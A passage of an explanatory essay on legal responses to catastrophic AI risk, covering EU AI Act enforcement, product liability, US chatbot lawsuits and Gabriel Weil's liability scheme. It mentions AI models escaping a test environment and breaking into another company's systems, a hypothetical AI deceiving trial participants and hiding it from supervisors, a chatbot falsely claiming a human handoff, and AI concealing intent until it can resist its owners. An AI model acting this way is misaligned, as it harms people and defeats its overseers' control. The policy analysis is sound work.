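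These checks make open deception risky, but they are less effective against honest overconfidence. An assessor who has missed a dangerous ability will not mention it in the report, and no employee will know to complain. Only a second set of tests is likely to reveal it, so the quality of outside evaluation matters more than the length of the company's paperwork.

### What the voluntary code leaves optional

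The duties in Article 55 bind every provider of a model with systemic risk, although critics sometimes call the whole system voluntary. Providers can choose only how they comply. A company that does not sign the code of practice must show that it complies in some other adequate way, and Christoph expects it to receive more requests for information than a signatory. Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed.

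The criticism is stronger when applied to particular safeguards. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", while the deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days come from the Code. So do the duty to learn from near misses, the compulsory assessment of cyber offence and the role for independent evaluators. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a different approach satisfies Article 55. If the Commission disagreed, it would have to win that argument case by case, perhaps in court, after the model was in use.

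Lawmakers could reduce this uncertainty by moving the deadlines and the treatment of near misses into the Act, though this would make them harder to change quickly. That tradeoff seems reasonable for the reporting rules, which are unlikely to become outdated, but poor for model testing methods.

### A small regulator

The unit that would use these powers had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that called for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

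Thirty-six people is less alarming if there are only 5 to 15 companies to supervise, which gives about two to seven people per company. The Commission enforces the rules for these models centrally, so the EU also avoids the differences between national authorities that weaken the GDPR. The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed a lead scientific adviser from Oxford.

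But the AI Office's workload will probably grow. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and the office has also taken on supervising many AI products, including those that developers build on their own models. It needs technical expertise as well as more staff. The chairs wanted the Commission to recruit the way Britain's AI Security Institute had, by hiring quickly and paying well above normal government salaries to attract people from the leading AI companies. The AI Office can enforce regulation, which the institute cannot, but it has fewer people able to judge what a company tells it.

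### Models that never leave the company

The Act is least clear about models that a company uses only for its own work, for example to write software or run experiments. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. Yet Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and under the Code companies should assess models throughout their lives, including before release. These provisions are fairly consistent with each other if the company later sells the model in Europe, but not if it never does.

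Official guidance helps with some cases. A company that builds its own model into an AI system can count as placing the model on the market. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that it does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the rules can apply to internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that used its most powerful model throughout its European offices would struggle to claim that the Act did not apply.

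A company that kept the model in California and let only its own researchers use it would have a stronger case, since it would have supplied nothing to the EU market. Such a model can still do damage. Stan reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Defenders of the Act can reply that nearly all the leading developers want to sell in Europe and that most internal models are early versions of products. The Code also requires a signatory's framework to take account of the models the company is developing or using, as well as those it sells. This closes much of the gap for companies that have signed. For companies that have not, the Commission would have to stretch a law about products on a market to cover a model that is not for sale. Clearer wording in the Act would be safer than relying on a court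 to accept that reading.

### The grid attack under the AI Act

If the attacker used a model with systemic risk from a company that sells in the EU and has signed the Code, the law would have applied long before the attack. The company would have told the Commission about the model, probably during training, and studied the model's ability to attack critical infrastructure. If tests showed that the model could get into a well-secured control system, the company would have needed safeguards that reduced the risk to a level it could defend to the AI Office. The attack might still succeed if the tests missed something or the safeguards failed.

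The near miss caused no death or blackout, but if the attacker got into the grid company's network, the developer may have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. If the defenders blocked the attack at the edge of the network, the developer probably doesn't have to report anything. It should still review its safeguards, and the AI Office can demand information from it even if no one has been harmed. But the AI Office first has to find out about the attack, and the grid company's own reports under the NIS2 directive go to cybersecurity authorities instead.

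After a successful attack, the developer would have to report to the AI Office within five days of discovering its model's role, or within two if the disruption counts as irreversible. The Commission could evaluate the model, ask the developer to restrict it, and fine the developer if it had broken the rules.

The result is much worse if the attacker used a downloaded model. Its provider would have had the same duty to assess the risk before release, but could not watch for misuse afterward, and a recall would not remove the attacker's copy. If the provider had never offered the model in the EU, the Act would not normally apply to it.

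The Act does not compensate the two hundred families in any of these versions, so they would have to rely on liability law. Its fines punish companies for breaking the rules, and a company that followed the rules carefully would pay nothing under the Act even if its model had made the attack possible.

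## What product liability law covers and what it leaves out

The families of the two hundred dead could sue under product liability law, which makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for the harm it causes. In Europe, and for many American claims, liability is strict, so the families would not have to prove that anyone was careless. They also would not have to be customers. A resident who has never used an AI model can in principle sue its developer, just as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes can sue the carmaker. Product liability therefore fits the grid attack better than data-protection law, which protects outsiders only from misuse of their data.

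### What a claimant must prove

A claimant must show that the product was defective, that they suffered a kind of damage the law covers, and that the defect caused it.

Unlike a heater that catches fire, a model that helps someone break into a control system may be working as its developer intended, because the same skills let honest engineers find and repair flaws. The claimant therefore usually has to argue that the developer should have designed the model differently. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that some systems keep changing after release, so there may be no fixed design to judge.

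Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost. The comparison resembles a formula for carelessness that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In its modern form, a company should take a precaution if

*B < P · L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the amount by which it lowers the probability of an accident, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens.

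Suppose better monitoring of accounts would cost $10 million a year and halve the risk of the grid attack. If the yearly risk is one in a thousand, monitoring saves an expected $15 million a year, and a model sold without it is arguably defective. If the risk is one in ten thousand, monitoring saves only $1.5 million, and the developer was right to omit it. A jury would have to choose between these risk estimates after the attack, when it is hard to believe the attack was ever unlikely.

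Causation may be harder still to prove. The attacker may have used several models and deleted the records. Even with a complete record, the developer can argue that another model would have served just as well, or that the attacker's crime, not the model, caused the deaths. Damage is easy to prove when someone has died, but most of the cost of a blackout is lost business, most of which product liability excludes.

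### The EU's new directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and eases some of these problems. It covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, while earlier products stay under the old rules. A later correction changed the date from December 9, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

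The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or the developer's servers, but it does not treat information as one. The Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the old rules in *Krone* (2021), after an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt but had no claim, because the mistake was in the advice, not in the newspaper as a physical object. A developer might likewise argue that a model's instructions for breaking into a substation are only information. That argument is much weaker if an AI agent carries out the break-in itself.

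The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If the attacker used a model that a university had published for anyone to download, the families would probably have no claim against the university under the directive.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider foreseeable use, including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The directive gives mild examples, such as misuse by a distracted machine operator or a child, and a developer would say that attacking a power grid is nothing like them.

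The families might have a stronger case if they relied on the AI Act. Under Article 10 of the directive, a court must presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If the developer had skipped the risk assessment required by Article 55 of the AI Act, the families could argue that this presumption applies. Courts have not yet had to decide whether Article 55 counts as a product safety requirement.

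Under Article 9, once claimants have shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant material, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Reed Smith calls this a significant change for countries where litigants have traditionally had little access to each other's documents. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is at least likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

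In the grid case, the families could ask for the model's test results and the attacker's conversations. But they would first need some sign that the attacker had used that developer's model, and an unknown attacker may not have left one.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. It also counts knowledge that emerges while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. For a model on the developer's servers, that period lasts as long as the service runs. The defence would be hard to use after a cyberattack, now that the AI Security Institute has published what leading models can do to a well-secured network. It is more likely to protect a developer when the danger is one that nobody had thought of, and such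 dangers account for much of the worry about catastrophe. EU member states may drop the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer remains fully liable for a defective product even if someone else, such as a hacker exploiting a security flaw, contributed to the damage. This rule helps the families most against the company that made the grid's control software. If the attacker got in through a flaw that made the software less safe than people have a right to expect, the attacker's crime does not reduce the company's liability, and the families don't need to find out which AI model the attacker used. However, control equipment often stays in service for decades, so most of it will be older than the directive. Claims also expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if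 an injury was slow to appear. Within that period, a claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

### Who can claim in Europe, and for what

Only natural persons have a right to compensation under the directive. Companies and public authorities have no claim of their own, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim.

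The directive also limits claims to death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. A claim cannot rest solely on discrimination, a breach of privacy, or pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury or damage to the claimant's own property.

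Within these limits, the new directive lets claimants recover more than the old one did. It covers property damage of any amount, while the old rules excluded the first €500, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. It also removes governments' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect. Germany had set its cap at €85 million. If 200 bereaved families had split that amount equally, each would have received €425,000, and injured people would have received nothing.

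A directive takes effect through national laws, and many governments looked likely to miss the December 9, 2026 deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken only initial steps and five with no visible progress. If a government is late, claimants cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company. The drafts also differ, and those of Finland and Sweden may conflict with the directive because they propose a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the presumptions.

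In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. It would have covered any type of victim, including businesses, and any type of damage for which national law allowed compensation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. Businesses that lose money in a blackout must now rely on each country's ordinary fault rules.

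### The American chatbot cases

American product liability is mostly state law, and judges have developed much of it case by case. A claimant can argue that a product's design was unreasonably dangerous (design defect) or that its maker did not tell people about a danger (failure to warn). When the first important chatbot case arrived, courts had long been unsure whether software was a product.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, mostly ones that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims.

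In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. The central point, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, was that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions. The judge was also not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In the grid attack, the distinction between design and expression would favour a claim that the developer failed to monitor accounts over a claim about a particular answer the model gave.

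The ruling carries limited weight. The court assumed Garcia's allegations were true and decided only that the claims could proceed. The defendants settled that case and four related ones in January 2026, according to AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*, so no jury or appeal court will review it.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

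California's courts have consolidated *Raine v. OpenAI* with eleven other cases in San Francisco, all listed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Another of the twelve concerns Zane Shamblin, who was 23. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), his parents allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep talking to suicidal users instead of disengaging, and that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation to a human when no human was there.

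The San Francisco court does not appear to have decided yet whether ChatGPT is a product. Google disputes the same point in a case about its chatbot, Gemini, with a motion arguing that product liability does not suit a chatbot's constantly changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). According to Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the courts are moving the other way. In *Garcia* and in recent social media litigation, judges refused to exclude software by definition and asked whether the complaint was really about design.

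The cases closest to the grid attack involve victims who were not using the chatbot. In August 2025 a former technology worker, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's estate alleges in the San Francisco proceedings that ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI also failed to halt a separate federal suit brought by Soelberg's own estate.

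In a Florida case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The ruling could matter more for catastrophic risk than any of the suicide cases, because someone planning to attack a grid would also hide the plan. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument, families bereaved by a grid attack should expect to face the same defense.

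State attorneys general filed eight of the 13 complaints from October 13 and 14, 2026, that Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, but also cite AI agents that committed computer crimes. Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. A state generally does not need an injured resident to enforce its consumer-protection law, so it might be able to bring a suit like this even after the near miss, if the developer had misled customers. The suit could lead to penalties or a court order, but it would not depend on product liability.

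### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle whether AI is a product by passing the AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan bill from September 2025 that would classify AI systems as products. Its Republican sponsor compared AI systems to a defective toy car in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The bill would make developers liable for defective design, failure to warn, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a company using someone else's system could be liable for altering or misusing it, but could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent. Individuals and state attorneys general could bring claims under federal law.

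Two proposals from October 2026 address AI agents more directly. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would make the developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) covers Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act in the House, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The residents of the blacked-out region would be third parties, so this draft could matter more to them than a declaration that AI is a product.

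None of these proposals appears to have become law. On the day Trahan released the draft, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate plan for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. At least some supporters of new AI law therefore seem to see making lawsuits easier and protecting against catastrophe as separate tasks.

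### Why some prefer to rely on the courts

Product liability does not require officials to forecast which dangers will matter. Few people drafting AI rules in 2021 were thinking about teenagers falling in love with chatbots, but Garcia could still sue, under principles much older than the technology. Those principles apply to models of every size, and they cost developers little if their products hurt nobody. Courts can also expect more of developers as safer designs become available.

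Lawsuits also uncover facts. In 1999 a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying sued the chemical company DuPont. The farmer's lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained internal documents showing that DuPont had known for years about the hazards of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, and in 2001 he sent the evidence to the Environmental Protection Agency. In 2005 DuPont settled with the agency for $16.5 million over failing to report what it knew. Discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, could do the same for AI. A suit over one death might reveal failed safety tests that also bear on much larger dangers, and a regulator could use those results to act before a catastrophe.

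Smaller cases can also settle legal questions in advance. If the Florida court explains how far a developer must guard against a user's crimes, developers will have some guidance before anyone attacks a power grid.

How well product liability works for catastrophic risk depends on whether smaller accidents of a similar kind happen first. Developers learn about emotional dependence from suicide cases, but very little about industrial control systems. Settlements can also keep evidence private and leave the law unsettled, as happened in *Garcia*. Officials don't have to predict the danger, but developers still do, because they must guess what a jury will later think a reasonable company should have foreseen.

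### The grid attack, loss by loss

Suppose the claimants can prove that the attacker used the model, that the model was defective, and that the defect caused the blackout. Suppose also that the $30 billion in losses consists of $3 billion in damage to household property, $2 billion in damage to business property such as spoiled stock, $20 billion in other lost business, and $5 billion in public costs.

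The largest item, lost income that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to its property, is among the hardest to recover. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), a contractor digging up a road cut the power cable to a steelworks. The owner recovered £368 for metal damaged in the furnace and £400 for the profit lost on that metal, but not the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches during the power cut. American courts mostly follow a similar rule. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a four-month gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes. The court saw no workable way to decide which of the many affected businesses could claim.

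Governments also have difficulty recovering their emergency costs. After the New York City blackout of 1977, the city sued the power company for the extra wages it had paid to police officers and other emergency workers. In *Koch v. Consolidated Edison* (1984), New York's highest court rejected this claim, although the company had been grossly negligent.

| Loss | EU directive | American product liability |
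|---|---|---|
| 200 deaths | Recoverable, in amounts set by national law | Recoverable |
| Household property ($3 billion) | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Business property ($2 billion) | Not recoverable if used only for work | Recoverable |
| Other lost business ($20 billion) | Not recoverable | Mostly not recoverable |
| Public costs ($5 billion) | Not recoverable | Mostly not recoverable |

If American courts awarded $5 million for each death, the deaths would add $1 billion to the total loss. A developer that lost every case would then pay about $6 billion of a $31 billion loss. In Shavell's model, even a developer that was certain to be sued and could afford to pay would take only the precautions suited to an accident a fifth as costly as the real one. If the chance of a suit were one in four, it would take precautions suited to an accident a twentieth as costly. Punitive damages could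 narrow this gap, but it would widen if the developer couldn't afford to pay what it owed.

The only loss from the near miss is what the grid company spent repelling the attack. That is pure economic loss, which the company might recover from the attacker but not from the developer. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September 2026 that lawyers doubted anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster.

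## Liability designed for catastrophic risk

A developer that lost every product liability case over the grid attack would pay only about a fifth of the loss and would owe nothing for the near miss. Some legal scholars think lawmakers could fix this by designing liability rules specifically for catastrophes. The best-known scheme comes from Gabriel Weil, an American law professor who wants liability to be the main legal control on AI risk. The case for his scheme depends largely on the four considerations that Shavell used to compare liability with regulation.

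### Shavell's comparison applied to AI developers

Shavell concluded that liability suits the risks of ordinary accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment usually need direct regulation as well. Advanced AI poses some risks of each kind.

Developers know more about their models than any legislature does. This favours liability, because a company that must pay for harm has a reason to use what it knows. The advantage is smaller if, as Weil believes, even the leading developers don't know how to make very capable models safe.

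Regulation has an advantage over liability, at least for the largest harms, because those responsible may be unable to pay for the damage. The chance that they will escape a lawsuit also favours regulation, though less clearly. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a thief who uses AI to steal a bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that AI harms are at least easier to trace than climate damage, where nobody can link a particular heatwave to a particular tonne of carbon dioxide. Both points seem right, but they apply to different cases. A customer whose own AI agent empties their account will have records of what it did, whereas an anonymous attacker may leave none.

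Administrative costs probably don't settle the choice between liability and regulation. A regulator needs staff every year, while courts cost nothing extra until someone is hurt. But only a few companies develop the most capable models, so supervising them is cheap compared with hearing claims from two hundred families and thousands of businesses.

Most participants in the AI debate would use both liability and safety regulation, as *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) recommended. They disagree about which to rely on more.

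### When a company cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied how this affects the care companies take. Suppose that a developer worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only 1 percent of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that eliminated the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected harm.

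Some developers, such as Google, are much richer than that. If a developer is worth $2 trillion, its owners could in principle lose the whole $1 trillion, so they would have reason to spend up to $10 billion to avoid it. The judgment-proof problem is therefore less serious for the richest developers. It still applies to start-ups, universities that publish models, and harms of many trillions of dollars.

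*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that strict liability can make the problem worse. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the company, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence law, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing, so being careful might save it from bankruptcy.

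In Ramakrishnan's second example, a developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. For each safety programme, the table shows its cost plus the expected harm, and its cost plus what the developer expects to pay under strict liability.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
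| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would want the comprehensive programme, but the company would choose the basic one. Negligence law helps somewhat. If courts required the advanced programme and excused any company that adopted it, the company would comply, because it would pay $50 million for safety rather than face an expected cost of $60 million under the basic programme. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the company would do better to ignore the requirement, choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. So when the possible harm is far greater than a company's assets, neither kind of liability is enough by itself to make the company take proper care. A regulator could require the comprehensive programme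 and shut down a company that refused.

### Weil's proposal

The first of Weil's three proposed changes to the law would make developers strictly liable for harm from their most advanced systems. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when people are careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites a neighbour, the owner must pay for the harm, however strong the cage was.

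Weil thinks courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. Similarly, a developer that had run all the standard tests could argue that it had taken reasonable care, even if nobody knew how to make the model safe and the sensible choice was to wait.

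Ramakrishnan disputes this account of the law. Courts can find it negligent to sell a product at all, as Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, one judge thought a club should not play at a ground if it could not do so without substantial risk to others. Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer that argued its model's crimes were impossible to predict. The disagreement matters less for catastrophes, because both kinds of liability fail when the company cannot pay.

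Weil's second change addresses that problem with compulsory insurance. The required coverage would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer could release the model only if it bought the coverage or showed that it had enough capital of its own. Developers would then pay for risk through their premiums from the day of release. An insurer that estimated a 1 percent chance of paying out $10 billion in a year would charge at least $100 million for that year's coverage.

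Compulsory insurance would also help with overconfident developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a "winner's curse", in which the companies most eager to release models are those that most underestimate the danger. An insurer would be more sceptical, because it would lose money if the developer was wrong. Weil admits that this part of the scheme is a hybrid of liability and regulation.

Insurance does not always make companies more careful. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that requiring insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a company is, but can weaken it when they cannot. A developer whose premium stays the same however careful it is has little reason to pay for extra tests. Such requirements can also keep out companies with few assets whose work would have been worthwhile.

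The third and most original change deals with harms too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and with human extinction, after which there would be nobody to sue. Weil would make developers pay for these risks earlier, through punitive damages (money awarded on top of compensation) in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants are badly hurt, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. If the court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

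That award is large enough only if such an accident was almost certain. If the chance was 1 percent, the developer would have expected to pay only $20 million for imposing a $2 billion risk, and the punitive damages would have to be $200 billion to make up the difference.

### How large the damages would have to be

A more extreme illustration shows how sensitive the scheme is to the estimate of risk. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a model has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident small enough to compensate, and a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. The punitive damages in each smaller case would then have to be

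*(1/1,000,000 × 8 billion × $10 million) ÷ 0.01 = $8 trillion*.

That is four times the value of a $2 trillion developer. If the chance of extinction is one in a billion, the award falls to $8 billion, or 0.4% of the developer's value. The same accident could therefore ruin the developer or cost it a manageable sum, depending on the chance of extinction, which nobody can measure.

In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil replies that juries need not be accurate, as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. But bankruptcy caps what a company pays, so awards that are too high can't fully offset awards that are too low. Suppose half of juries would award $8 trillion and half $8 billion, for an average of about $4 trillion. A company worth $2 trillion can't pay more than that, so it would expect to pay only about $1 trillion. Jurors would also have to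 value lives as regulators do, but American courts usually award less than that for a death, partly because they don't count what the victim's life was worth to the victim.

Weil also points out that any policy depends on an estimate of the risk. A regulator has to make that estimate before the model fails, while a jury can learn from how it failed. This is a good reason to leave difficult estimates until later, but some safety rules are worth having across a wide range of estimates. In the illustration, a $5 million test that removes a tenth of the extinction risk saves an expected $8 billion if that risk is one in a million, and $8 million if it is one in a billion. A regulator could require the test without deciding which estimate was right, whereas a jury has to choose an amount of damages.

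A fixed formula might make damages awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a checklist of ways an AI system could become a threat, with damages rising steeply for each item the system met. Weil considers such items too arbitrary and often a matter of degree, but would welcome a formula based on quantities that juries could estimate more easily.

Existing law is another obstacle, because American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would exclude most AI accidents. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also suggested that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the clinical trial example is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks judges could change the rules but probably won't, and hopes that a statute giving developers clear notice would ease the constitutional problem.

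### Whether smaller accidents will come first

Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if catastrophes arrive without smaller accidents first. If there are 1,000 of these "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount a company can insure. With only ten, they can account for harms up to ten times that amount. In 2024 Weil understood that the largest policies covered about $10 billion, so the limit would be $10 trillion in the first case and $100 billion in the second.

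Liability can work even if the accidents never happen, because developers who expect to be punished for them may prevent them. But this requires developers to think such accidents are likely unless they take care. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist its owners might give no warning. Weil thinks other systems would reveal themselves earlier, because they had small goals or because they tried to take control and failed.

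Events in 2026 give this some support. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did limited damage, but more capable or more destructive models might have done much more. One incident of this kind does not show that a less harmful one would precede every type of catastrophe.

Developers might also prevent only the accidents that lead to lawsuits. Suppose a cheap filter cuts the chance of the smaller accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent but leaves the one-in-a-million chance of extinction unchanged. The developer's expected punitive damages fall by 90 percent, although the world is hardly safer. To restore the incentive, courts would have to raise each award from $8 trillion to $80 trillion, which no company could pay.

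Weil recognises this danger and would award the largest punitive damages where preventing the small accident would also have helped prevent the catastrophe. A developer that fixed the deception in the clinical trial by making the system more honest in general would reduce both risks. Where the two risks have different causes, though, the damages would be small and would do little to deter developers from taking the catastrophic risk.

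Ramakrishnan worries more that developers would choose not to look for risks. A test that reveals a dangerous ability also creates evidence that the company knew about it, which could later increase the damages. Strict liability reduces this problem because victims need not prove carelessness, but proof that the company knew would still matter for punitive damages. Society relies on developers to discover most risks, so a law that discourages them from looking could do real harm. A company already facing a ruinous judgment might also take greater risks, since only a very profitable new model could save it.

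### Centrepiece or gap-filler

The debate about how much liability can do began with two articles in 2024. Van der Merwe and colleagues argued in May that liability should fill the gap until governments adopt proper regulation, and then support that regulation. They would probably choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. Weil replied in August that liability should be the centrepiece, with other policies covering what it misses.

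Van der Merwe and colleagues see advantages in lawsuits. Courts can judge each case on its facts, whereas a regulator's rules fall out of date, and companies would find it harder to influence judges in many states than one agency. Liability can also push developers to do more than the rules require. But cases often take years, most settle without creating any new law, and judges and jurors may not understand the technology. Damages also cannot deter a company from risking harm that would cost more than the company is worth.

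Weil proposes punitive damages and insurance to answer the last objection, and legislation to answer the complaint about slowness. Parliaments can announce strict liability before anyone is hurt, and companies will respond because they expect to pay. Weil also thinks regulators can make companies follow known safety practices but cannot easily make them invent new ones. A developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes would profit from research that reduced that harm.

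Their most important disagreement is about the benefits of AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that developers would release too little under strict liability, because they would bear all the costs of their models while other people enjoy many of the benefits. Weil would reward those benefits with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replied in 2026 that a general subsidy would not change which requests a model refuses. If a user asks for code that is almost certainly for honest work but could be used in an attack, a developer strictly liable for any attack gains by making the model refuse, however large its subsidy.

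This is a serious objection to strict liability for all AI harms, a rule that *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also opposes. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, prefer different rules for different uses and harms. The objection is weaker against a rule confined to catastrophes. In July, the Future of Life Institute published a model bill with such a rule, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by those models. A developer would then have less reason to refuse everyday requests than if it were strictly liable for all harms, though it might still restrict tools for finding software flaws, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

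Even this narrower rule would probably need a statute. Courts rarely treat selling a dangerous object as an abnormally dangerous activity, because the danger comes from how the buyer uses it. Ramakrishnan cites guns as an example. Under an influential modern summary of American accident law, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous, and models with dangerous abilities may soon be common.

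The two camps are closer than the words "centrepiece" and "gap-filler" suggest, because Weil accepts that liability cannot deal with everything. Some models may need protection against theft by foreign governments, and nobody could sue a developer merely because its published research led a rival to act more recklessly. *The Limits of Liability* (Weil, 2024) adds that the threat of damages would have little effect on officials if a government took over the leading developers.

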